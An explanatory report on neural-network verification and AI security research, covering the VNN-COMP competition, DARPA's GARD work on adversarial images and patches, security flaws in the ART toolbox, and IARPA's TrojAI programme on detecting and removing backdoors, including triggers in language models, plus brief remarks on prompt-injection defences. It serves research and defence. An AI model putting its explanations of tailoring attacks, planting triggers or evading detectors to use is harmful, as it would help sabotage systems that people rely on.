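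Researchers who verify neural networks have had a shared benchmark since 2020, whereas XAI left none. The benchmark is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on machines of equal cost to check whether particular networks obey particular rules. DARPA did not set it up as part of Assured Autonomy, but the two are closely connected. The listed general chairs of VNN-COMP are Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, whose group makes NNV, and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University.

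The competition grew from eight teams in 2025 to eleven teams with thirteen tools in 2026, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing.

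The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. NNV came fifth with 1,991, and n2v, its new Python-based successor, came eighth. Marabou did not compete, although its developers supplied one of the benchmarks. The programme's tools therefore remain useful for comparison, but other groups now make the strongest ones.

Progress on older problems has been rapid. The networks in one benchmark, ACAS Xu, advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions and have about 13,000 parameters each. The original checks took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of just under two minutes per question. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about it and NNV answered none.

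However, a network's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change. α,β-CROWN resolved only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, even though no colour value could change by more than 1/255. Transformers combine their inputs in ways that are harder to bound.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of those questions, but this result needs caution because the organisers can catch a false proof only if someone finds an input that breaks the rule. The benchmark's designers had removed the questions for which a standard attack found such an input. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Checkable proofs would matter even more in an assurance case,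 where there may be no other tool to expose a mistake.

One of the competition's benchmarks also involves taxiing. It joins a controller that steers from images to a second network that generates those images from four numbers, two for the plane's position and angle and two for changes in the surroundings. Having so few inputs makes verification manageable, and NNV solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not include ones with an awkward shadow or a runway intersection.

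Outside the competition, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports results on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks exposed no false results in 150 tests on GPT-2. At one setting, however, the method certified only 40% of cases with that factor, compared with 54% with a factor of 1.5. Because the factor was chosen by experiment, the method's results are not strictly proven. Current leading language models are more than a thousand times larger than GPT-2.

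Vibecheck, which Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second in 2026. It answered 3,108 questions in the main track and got none wrong. Its techniques include star sets, a way of describing a network's possible outputs that NNV's developers had applied to neural networks in 2019. If AI can write a better tool than NNV in two months, keeping old code running may matter less than having published methods and good benchmarks for testing new code. However, Bak was already an expert and had written an earlier verification tool.

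### The portal and the tools still in development

DARPA had promised public tools from the start, and the programme collected them on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a website that lists about 25 tools in seven categories, from formal verification to recovery after a failure. Some are much less specific to assurance, such as a general implementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm. Assured Autonomy Tools Portal (2021) describes an online service where registered users could try tools in ready-made design studios, with documentation, videos and worked examples. This makes the tools easier to try for the first time, but somebody has to maintain the service as well as the tools.

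Scenic and VerifAI are in the best condition of the well-known entries. Both had new releases in May 2026 on PyPI, the main index of Python software. Researchers are also building on Scenic. *ScenicProver* (Vin, 2025) presents a framework that combines evidence about a system's parts into a probabilistic guarantee about the whole, which is close to what Assured Autonomy set out to provide.

NNV is also under active development. *NNV3* (2026) adds support for video classifiers and networks that work on graphs, and a mode that handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV requires MATLAB, a commercial programming environment, and its developers wrote n2v partly to remove that obstacle. A second major version of Marabou has come out since the programme began. It is less clear whether anyone still actively develops Verisig or KeYmaera X. Release dates are evidence that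 a tool is maintained, but they do not show how much it is used.

The people who worked on the tools have also continued their work. Vardhan, in *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, describes working on the programme at Vanderbilt in 2019 and 2020, then publishing papers on finding rare failures and detecting unfamiliar inputs in 2021 and 2022. Fremont, who held posts at Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Cruz, during the taxiing study, now helps train newcomers. Ashwin, a computer science student at Santa Cruz, joined Fremont and Vin to work on Scenic in 2026 through Google Summer of Code, which pays beginners to contribute to open-source software.

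DARPA has also kept paying for research on the original problem. In its call for a later programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), DARPA again asked for "robust, assured" AI, this time by combining machine learning with explicit logical reasoning. Ladner and colleagues list ANSR among the funders of the work behind the 2026 competition.

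## DARPA's GARD programme and its testbed for attacks on AI

Verification tools prove how a system behaves on a precisely described set of inputs, but an attacker can choose an input outside that set. DARPA set up GARD to protect machine learning against attackers more generally. Its first manager, Hava Siegelmann, wanted systems that were "safe and incapable of being deceived", according to DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

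The programme promised a theory of why these systems can be deceived, defences against broad classes of attack, and realistic ways of testing those defences. DARPA would not fund research that aimed only to stop one specific attack. The best general defence at the time was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own images and train the network on the results. It protects against any attack whose changes stay below a set size, but it is slow and gives little protection against other kinds of change. DARPA admitted in its call for proposals that the field was growing pessimistic, because attacks seemed easier to design than defences and some theoretical work suggested that deep networks would always be open to attack.

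Siegelmann left DARPA unexpectedly, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over shortly before the work began. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 interview *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said that the programme had about 15 partners and that universities did most of the research. Companies also took part, including Intel, which led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Intel, 2020).

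### How small changes and stickers fool a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. An attacker with a copy of an image classifier can calculate, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, and then change every pixel slightly in that direction.

Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every change pushes the total in the same direction, it moves by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.1. A network can therefore handle noisy camera images well and still fail against an attacker. Real networks are more complicated,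 but the effect on them is just as severe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that small changes can often reduce a system's accuracy to random guessing, even on tasks where it normally does better than people.

DARPA wanted defences against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A "white box" attacker knows everything about the network, while a "black box" attacker can only send it inputs and see the answers. A "blind" attacker cannot query the network at all, and has to build the attack on another network and hope it also works on the target.

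Attackers who can't edit the digital image can put something in front of the camera. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene. The attacker doesn't need to hide it, so its colours can be as extreme as the printer allows, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Turek, by then a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, gave the example of a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus.

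### The four public outputs

In December 2021, about halfway through the programme, DARPA (2021) announced a public collection of a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset and teaching material. DARPA had kept military systems and data out of GARD, which made it easier to publish the results.

The testbed is Armory, from the company Two Six Technologies. A tester describes the test in a configuration file, and Armory runs it and saves the measurements. Another team can repeat the test from the same file or change only the attack. Before Armory, researchers tended to write their own test code, so two papers could report different results for the same defence without anyone knowing why.

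Armory also comes with ready-made scenarios, each with a description of the attacker. Armory's *Scenarios* describes one in which software sorts satellite images into 45 types of scene while a human operator pays little attention. The attacker may therefore make changes that a careful viewer would notice, but not ones that stand out at a glance. Other scenarios involve recognising speakers, transcribing speech, and reading traffic signs after somebody has tampered with the training images.

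Undefended models performed poorly under attack. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* covers street scenes from a driving simulator, some viewed from above. On the overhead test images, a patch reduced an object detector's score from 0.60 to 0.04 and raised its false detections from 3.6 to 54.1 per image. The score of a detector that also used a depth sensor fell less, from 0.58 to 0.19, even though the attack altered the depth readings too. These tests used only 15 images, so the exact figures mean little. An extra sensor doesn't always help. In a scenario that combines radar with ordinary satellite images, an attack that altered just one of the two, over 5% of the image, cut accuracy from 58% to zero.

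IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018, the year before DARPA announced GARD. ART is a Python library of attacks and defences that developers can apply to their own models. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, version 1.4, from 2020, covered four kinds of threat. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to get a wrong answer, and in poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. Extraction means copying a model by asking it many questions. Inference means using a model's answers to learn private facts about the people in its training data.

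GARD focused mainly on evasion and poisoning. According to DARPA, its contributions to ART included datasets, evaluation methods and "entire processes". Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD took IBM's existing library and "made it better". Version 1.4 added object detection and speech recognition, which Armory's scenarios needed, but IBM Research did not credit DARPA for either. The acknowledgement in PyPI's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* is no more specific, describing the material as "partially" based on work that DARPA supported.

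Draper intended ART for developers of AI systems and Armory for the separate teams that test them, including teams testing products their organisation has bought. Armory takes most of its attacks from ART.

APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. Each patch is meant to make an object detector report one of ten kinds of object where there is none. *APRICOT* (2019) presents it as the first public dataset of its kind. The paper came out in December 2019, the month GARD was due to start. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that supplied GARD's datasets, must therefore have had most of the photographs before the programme's teams began work.

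Google Research supplied the teaching material, a set of "test dummies". These are defences that resemble common ideas from the literature and that Google's researchers know to be broken. Students practise by working out how each one fails. DARPA wanted the material because researchers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

### Why each defence needs its own attack

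A defence can look strong only because it was tested with an attack designed for something else. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends that researchers use an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

In an invented example, a classifier correctly labels 90% of clean images and 10% of images altered by a standard attack. Its developers add a step that compresses each image before classification. Accuracy drops to 88% on clean images and rises to 80% under the standard attack. A tester who knows about the compression then designs an attack that still works after it, and accuracy under this new attack is only 15%.

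GARD's first score, the share of lost accuracy that a defence wins back, gives very different verdicts on the two tests:

Standard attack: (80 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.875

Tailored attack: (15 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.0625

The defence scored well above DARPA's phase 2 target of 0.7 on the standard test, but far below even the phase 1 target of 0.3 on the tailored test.

Compression can hide a weakness from a tester without removing it, because compression involves rounding. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the usual method of calculating which changes are harmful gives no useful answer. One remedy is to assume, for that calculation only, that compression leaves the image unchanged. The calculation then gives only approximate directions for changing the pixels, but these are often good enough.

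Armory's baseline figures show how easily a weak test can make a defence look better than it is. In the satellite scenario, accuracy fell from 93% to 6% under an attack that altered the whole image. Ordinary JPEG compression raised it to 40%, a score of 0.39, which was enough to pass DARPA's phase 1 target for that measure. But Armory's developers had prepared the attack on the undefended model. Compression did not help against a patch attack, where accuracy was 23% without it and 21% with it.

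*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how to test a defence properly. The researchers read the papers on thirteen published defences for possible weaknesses, then built an attack for each. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply. The researchers concluded that this process cannot be automated, because each attack needs adjusting by hand. A toolbox such as ART can supply the parts for a tailored attack, but a person still has to find the defence's weaknesses.

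APRICOT's patches are already printed and photographed, so a tester can't redesign them for a new defence. GARD's testers later used Dynamic APRICOT, whose photographs show green screens instead of patches. Each photograph comes with a record of the lighting, so software can insert a new patch realistically. One attack in Armory's baseline tests fooled the detector 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression.

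DARPA required GARD to rely on published attack methods and did not allow its teams to spend their awards inventing new ones. According to Armory's documentation, most scenarios include tailored attacks. Testers can tailor an attack within DARPA's restriction by adapting a published method to a new defence, but a real attacker has no reason to use only published methods.

### Finding the patch and covering it

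In the GARD-funded paper *Segment and Complete* (2021), Liu, Levine and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland proposed SAC, a defence that finds an adversarial patch in an image and blacks it out before the image reaches the object detector.

SAC first uses a small neural network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. Attackers can try to fool this network too, so the researchers trained it on patches designed to fool it. The marks may still have gaps, so a second step checks every position where a square patch could be and covers each square that matches the marks closely enough. If the marks are nearly right, this step is certain to cover the whole patch.

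The researchers tested SAC on 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and 1,000 satellite images from xView. They placed one square patch at random in each image and repeated the test three times. The table shows the COCO results for patches of 100 by 100 pixels. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects in the right places without reporting objects that aren't there.

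| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Smoothing the image | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Compression and smoothing lose nearly all of their benefit when the attack is tailored to them, while SAC loses one point. If these scores are used in place of accuracy, JPEG compression recovers 66% of the loss under the standard attack and 10% under the tailored one. SAC recovers 86% under the tailored attack, which would meet DARPA's phase 2 target but not the final target of 95%. SAC also recovers seven times as much as adversarial training does, more than the factor of three DARPA had asked for. On the satellite images, SAC recovers only 77%.

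Most of SAC's strength against a tailored attack came from training its marking network on patches meant to fool it. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 18.7 with the basic network alone, 40.5 after this training, and 44.0 when SAC also covered whole squares.

The test on real photographs is less convincing. In 138 photographs from APRICOT, SAC reduced the number of successful attacks from eleven (7.97%) to three (2.17%). The patches were weak to begin with, because their makers had designed them for other detectors.

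Liu and colleagues also designed the tailored attack themselves. They used the strongest one they could find, but people who build a defence may not be the best at breaking it. Two years later, *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) reported that patches resembling natural pictures evaded SAC, possibly because SAC had been trained on patches that look like noise. DARPA had hoped to fund defences that would withstand this kind of change in attack.

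### How far the defences got

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 financial year, when DARPA planned to wind the programme down, and nothing for 2025. In March 2024, Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against altered images and physical patches, and that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. "State of the art" is a modest standard in this field because most defences fail. DefenseScoop's report of the talk includes no scores from Turek to compare with the 2019 targets.

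In the Open Source Initiative interview, Draper didn't think any one defence could be perfect forever, and expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other as they do in the rest of computer security. The theory had made less progress than the tools. Cryptographers can say how much harder a code becomes to break when its key gets longer, but Draper acknowledged that nobody could yet do the equivalent for a neural network. A year before its funding ended, the programme was therefore still a long way from its first objective.

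Researchers have not become more optimistic since. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which appeared in 2025 and in conference proceedings in 2026, describes slow progress even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and attributes it partly to weak evaluations. It argues that large language models have made progress harder. A researcher can define an attack on an image classifier as any change below a certain size that produces the wrong label. A language model has no single task, so it is harder to define an attack, let alone measure whether a defence has stopped it.

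Some tests of defences for newer AI models repeat an old mistake: they use attacks that take no account of the defence. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found this in many academic tests of defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI system will read, such as an email, in the hope that the system will obey them. Google's researchers tailored their attacks to the defences they tested.

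Some newer defences check each action an AI agent is about to take against a fixed set of rules, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a way to test these defences against an attacker who knows the rules. It warns that if they fail as the earlier ones did, "the field is repeating its mistake". GARD's approach to evaluation is still needed because the problem it was meant to help solve is still open. GARD did not invent this approach, since the 2018 paper on adaptive attacks came before the programme.

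### ART and Armory after the funding

Draper hoped that ART would come to work like antivirus software. When somebody published a new attack, developers around the world would write a defence and distribute it through ART, and companies already using the toolbox could install it quickly. Users' protection would therefore depend on the toolbox staying up to date. Draper expected IBM to maintain ART after 2024 and Two Six to maintain Armory.

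IBM had already donated ART to the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects, in 2020. ART joined the foundation's AI branch that June. In December 2021 the branch, LF AI & Data, made it a "graduate" project, a status for projects with wide adoption, contributors from several organisations and open rules for making decisions. By then its contributors included people from Microsoft, General Motors, Intel, DARPA and several GARD partners.

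ART releases continued after the programme. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, version 1.20.0 added support for newer versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. It also dropped two old machine learning frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that worked only with them. This leaves the maintainers with less code to look after, but anyone repeating an experiment that used those attacks needs an older version of ART.

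Version 1.20.1 followed on 7 July 2025 and was still the latest in June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. The software index OpenTrain AI gives 12 December 2025 as the date of the last change to ART's code, which suggests that some work continued after the release but never reached people who install the packaged version.

The gap began to matter on 12 May 2026, when three security flaws in ART became public. All three are in the part that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs on groups of computers. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) explains that this part runs a setting supplied by the user as code, so an attacker can take over the computer by entering a program as the setting. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, in *CVE-2026-31228* (2026).

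Another flaw lets an attacker hide a program inside a model file, and the program runs when ART loads the model to test it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-31229* also rates this flaw critical. This is awkward for a security tool, because people have good reason to test models they don't trust. Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-31230* (2026) describes the remaining flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into the settings of a test script.

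The software company Red Hat rates all three flaws as high rather than critical. Its entry for the model-file flaw, Red Hat Bugzilla's *Bug 2476638 (CVE-2026-31229)* (2026), was still marked "new" on 8 July 2026, two months after the disclosure. It listed no fixed version, even though ART had a respected foundation, many contributors and a large company behind it. The flaws don't affect someone who uses ART's attacks and defences without the Kubeflow part.

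Armory has a smaller base. According to a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, Two Six rewrote it as armory-library, a more flexible package that users can combine with their own code, and reserved the original for GARD's teams. The new version is built on ART, so it depends on ART's maintainers as well as its own. Nobody had changed its public code for eight months when Ecosyste.ms recorded it.

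## IARPA's TrojAI programme and its public datasets

TrojAI's researchers worked on models that someone may already have sabotaged, whereas GARD's mostly defended intact models against deceptive inputs. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the agency wanted software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly" detect sabotage before a model was deployed.

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger, such as a yellow sticky note on a stop sign, appears in the input. An attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, because users would otherwise notice the model's mistakes.

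IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy or download them without seeing the training data, as Reese and colleagues explain in the programme's final report. A detector therefore has to work from the model and perhaps a few ordinary examples.

IARPA added the removal of backdoors to TrojAI in 2022 because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. The research teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, finished in December 2024. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reported soon afterwards that the final report might never become public, but it appeared in January 2026.

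### A dataset made of models

NIST and the other evaluators trained 19,264 models for 27 datasets and put backdoors in about half of them. They needed so many because a backdoor detector takes a whole model as its input, just as an image classifier takes an image. The models perform tasks such as recognising traffic signs, answering questions, spotting malware and playing simple games. They range from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and together take up about 3.3 terabytes.

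The evaluators divided most of the datasets into three parts. They published the training models so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the test models on NIST's computers for scoring. Teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, so they could tune their detectors to the test models by trial and error. The evaluators held back the third set of models to check for such tuning.

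Each submission had to be a container, a single file that packages a program with the other software it needs. NIST's system ran the container on an isolated virtual machine with no internet connection, then returned the scores and logs. IARPA wanted automatic detection, so the test models were withheld from the researchers, who could otherwise have examined them by hand. For an official score, a container also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar models. This makes the detectors more useful after the programme ends, since in principle a later user can adapt one without the team that wrote it.

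The evaluators published fewer training models as the programme went on, from 1,000 in the first image round to two in a language-model round in October 2024. This made the later rounds more realistic, because someone who buys a model is unlikely to have hundreds of similar ones with known backdoors.

NIST has since made test models public too. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) offers the test set from a round on game-playing agents, and its catalogue entry shows an update in September 2026. Outside researchers can now try their detectors on the models NIST used for scoring, but they can't repeat the blind test because the models are no longer secret.

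Another release contains models left out of the official rounds. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 of them. Some were spares, and others were too inaccurate or had triggers that worked too rarely. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* warns that these models may be unfit for their stated purpose. The catalogue's download link leads to a Google Drive folder, so access depends on somebody keeping that folder open.

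The programme also left open-source software for producing test models, described in *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020). SRI's team published the code for several of its detectors.

### Scoring a detector

A detector estimates the probability that each model contains a backdoor. The evaluators first scored these estimates by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a probability of p, the penalty is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 for p = 0.5, 2.3 for p = 0.9 and 6.9 for p = 0.999. For a poisoned model, one with a backdoor, the penalty is −ln(p).

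Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. Conversely, one Indiana University detector in an August 2020 round scored badly even though it ranked poisoned models above clean ones more often than chance would. Its average penalty was 6.19, while a program that always answered 0.5 would have received 0.69.

The evaluators therefore switched to ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as their main measure. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

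Suppose a detector gives three poisoned models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a poisoned model with a clean one. The table shows whether the poisoned model has the higher score in each pair.

| | Clean, 0.7 | Clean, 0.3 | Clean, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned, 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
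| Poisoned, 0.4 | No | Yes | Yes |

The poisoned model has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Halving every score would not change the ROC-AUC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

A user still has to choose the score at which to flag a model as poisoned. This detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.89, but with a threshold of 0.5 it misses one poisoned model and flags one clean model.

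False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. A detector might catch 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, as in TrojAI's tests, nine out of ten of its alarms are correct. If only 10 models in 10,000 are poisoned, it raises 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones, even though its ROC-AUC is the same.

### Looking for traces in the weights

The teams settled on two main ways to find a backdoor. One is weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. ICSI's version calculates simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, along with measures of the layer's overall structure. An ordinary classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations tend to indicate a backdoor.

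Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, used a simpler test on the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger makes the network give the same answer for any image, the row for that answer has to respond to a much wider range of images than the other rows do. Positive weights tend to build up in it as a result. Suppose the rows of a five-answer network add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 6.4. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for outliers, divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

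(6.4 − 2.3) / (6.4 − 1.9) = 0.91

A result this close to 1 marks the fifth answer as suspicious.

Weight analysis can be very fast because it doesn't need to run the model. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to check all the models in a round on malicious PDF files, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. But weight analysis has to be trained on similar models with known backdoors, and it tends to do worse on larger models, where an attacker can spread the change over many weights. Its output is only a probability, and it doesn't identify a trigger that an investigator could test.

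### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a small change to ordinary inputs that makes a model give a particular wrong answer to nearly all of them. In a clean image classifier, this usually takes a large change. If a small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor, and the patch is evidence that a person can test.

The search can be very slow because the attacker's intended answer is unknown. When the programme moved to models that locate several objects in a picture, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, cut the time to a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising combinations of object, location and wrong answer.

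The method works best on small, consistent triggers. Some of TrojAI's triggers were colour filters over the whole image, which a search for a small patch can miss. Detectors can also raise false alarms on clean models, which can learn false shortcuts in training, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural Trojans", and they can behave much like planted backdoors. One team's software compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes of image and dismisses it if it just reproduces those differences.

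People may also struggle to recognise a reconstructed trigger. The Software Engineering Institute, one of the evaluators, entered a tool in a 2024 competition where 100 people tried to identify recovered triggers from eight options. They identified a clownfish patch 92% of the time but a wood-grain texture only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The table compares the ROC-AUC of ICSI's weight analysis with the best results that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion for the same rounds. SRI's method for the game-playing agents, however, measured how observations influenced their choices and did not reconstruct a trigger.

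| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The programme's original target was to close half the gap between guessing and a perfect score, which means reducing cross-entropy from 0.69 to about 0.35. Purdue's detectors met this target in all twelve rounds for which the final report gives their results, but the report gives them only for rounds where trigger inversion worked acceptably.

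Language models needed a different approach, partly because words can't be changed gradually as pixels can. Purdue's BAIT looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the possible first word of that response and checks whether the model continues with the same text, with unusually high confidence, whatever the prompt. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round.

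That round had only 12 test models. If half were poisoned, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the score is unlikely to be luck. But every backdoor in those models had a fixed phrase as its trigger and a fixed text as its response. An attacker who wants a model to write insecure code doesn't need it to produce the same text every time, so BAIT might not detect such a backdoor.

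### Weaker backdoors

The official rounds also made detection easier by including only backdoors that worked reliably. In the April 2024 round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. A real attacker may accept a lower success rate, especially if many people use the model or the trigger can appear many times.

The Software Engineering Institute tested the detectors on weaker backdoors, using models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds. For the language-model round, it found 12 models that performed well on ordinary questions but whose triggers all fell short of the 95% requirement. It then reran each team's best detector on these models. Four of the detectors had perfect scores on the official test, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

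An earlier round on question answering gave a much more encouraging result. When the institute reran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on the weaker models, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The official models had to score above 0.75 at producing the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present, while most of the weaker models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none above 0.6.

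So a weak backdoor is not always hard to find, but detectors for language models may depend more on the backdoor being strong. BAIT, for example, looks for unusual confidence, and a model that responds to its trigger only some of the time may show less confidence. The institute did not test this explanation, and with 12 models, a few changes in the ranking can change the score a lot.

Detectors also had trouble with unfamiliar models. NIST ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on data from the other two. SRI's entry for the last of the three did well on its own round but poorly on the two before it. Later entries from Purdue and Rutgers University did better on earlier rounds, which suggests that the changing tests pushed some teams towards more general methods. A later analysis found that many detectors were still very sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained.

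### Removing a backdoor

Someone can always remove a backdoor by destroying the model, so the evaluators needed a score that also counted the damage. They called it fidelity. Let A be the trigger's success rate before treatment and B its success rate afterwards. Let C be the model's ordinary accuracy before treatment and D its accuracy afterwards. Then

fidelity = ((A − B) / A) × (D / C)

If treatment cuts the trigger's success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

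In the image round, a simple method that deletes some of the weights scored 0.52. SRI's best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). It corrects the internal signals of the running network without changing the weights, using 300 ordinary images for comparison.

Language models were much harder to repair. For these, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In late December 2024, the best of seven entries on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time on average after its treatment. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models scored only 25% on the exam, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

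Even a score of 0.52 overstates how well the best entry worked. The evaluators set the first part of the formula to 1 for clean models, which have no backdoor to remove. A program that did nothing would therefore score 1 on every clean model and 0 on every poisoned one. The leaderboard averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so it would average 9/21, or 0.43.

Reese and colleagues list the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem. Treatment can weaken a backdoor, but the model's owner can't be certain that nothing remains. Detection methods also transfer poorly between domains. The general idea behind a method may carry over from images to text, but adapting it to each new domain took the teams a lot of work.

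They are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a particular phrase. The programme did not cover speech, AI agents built on language models, or advanced reasoning models, and it did little with models of more than seven billion parameters. The perfect scores in the April 2024 round are therefore weak evidence about the models most people now use.

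IARPA's public statements were sometimes less cautious. In February 2024, Reese said that the teams were making great strides in proving that this was "not an unsolvable problem" (IARPA, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, 2024). Yet that November, IARPA's *TrojAI* fact sheet still described most such attacks as "currently undetectable or unknown", though that wording may have been out of date. The final report's conclusion that TrojAI achieved its core objectives is fair for many of the models in its tests, but not for the general-purpose detector that IARPA had set out to deliver.

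### Who used the data

Reese told SIGNAL Media that the programme's research and evaluation teams had produced just over 150 publications, which is a measure of their output rather than of its use by others. He also said that TrojAI's data seemed to have become a standard for research on this kind of attack. The final report repeats the claim about the data, though it also says that outside engagement fell short of the organisers' hopes. Evidence that the data became a standard therefore has to come from papers by outside researchers.

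As an example of outside use, Reese cited a presentation at a Black Hat security conference by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute had no part in TrojAI, but Reese said it had used the programme's data to develop a kind of firewall for agents that learn by trial and error.

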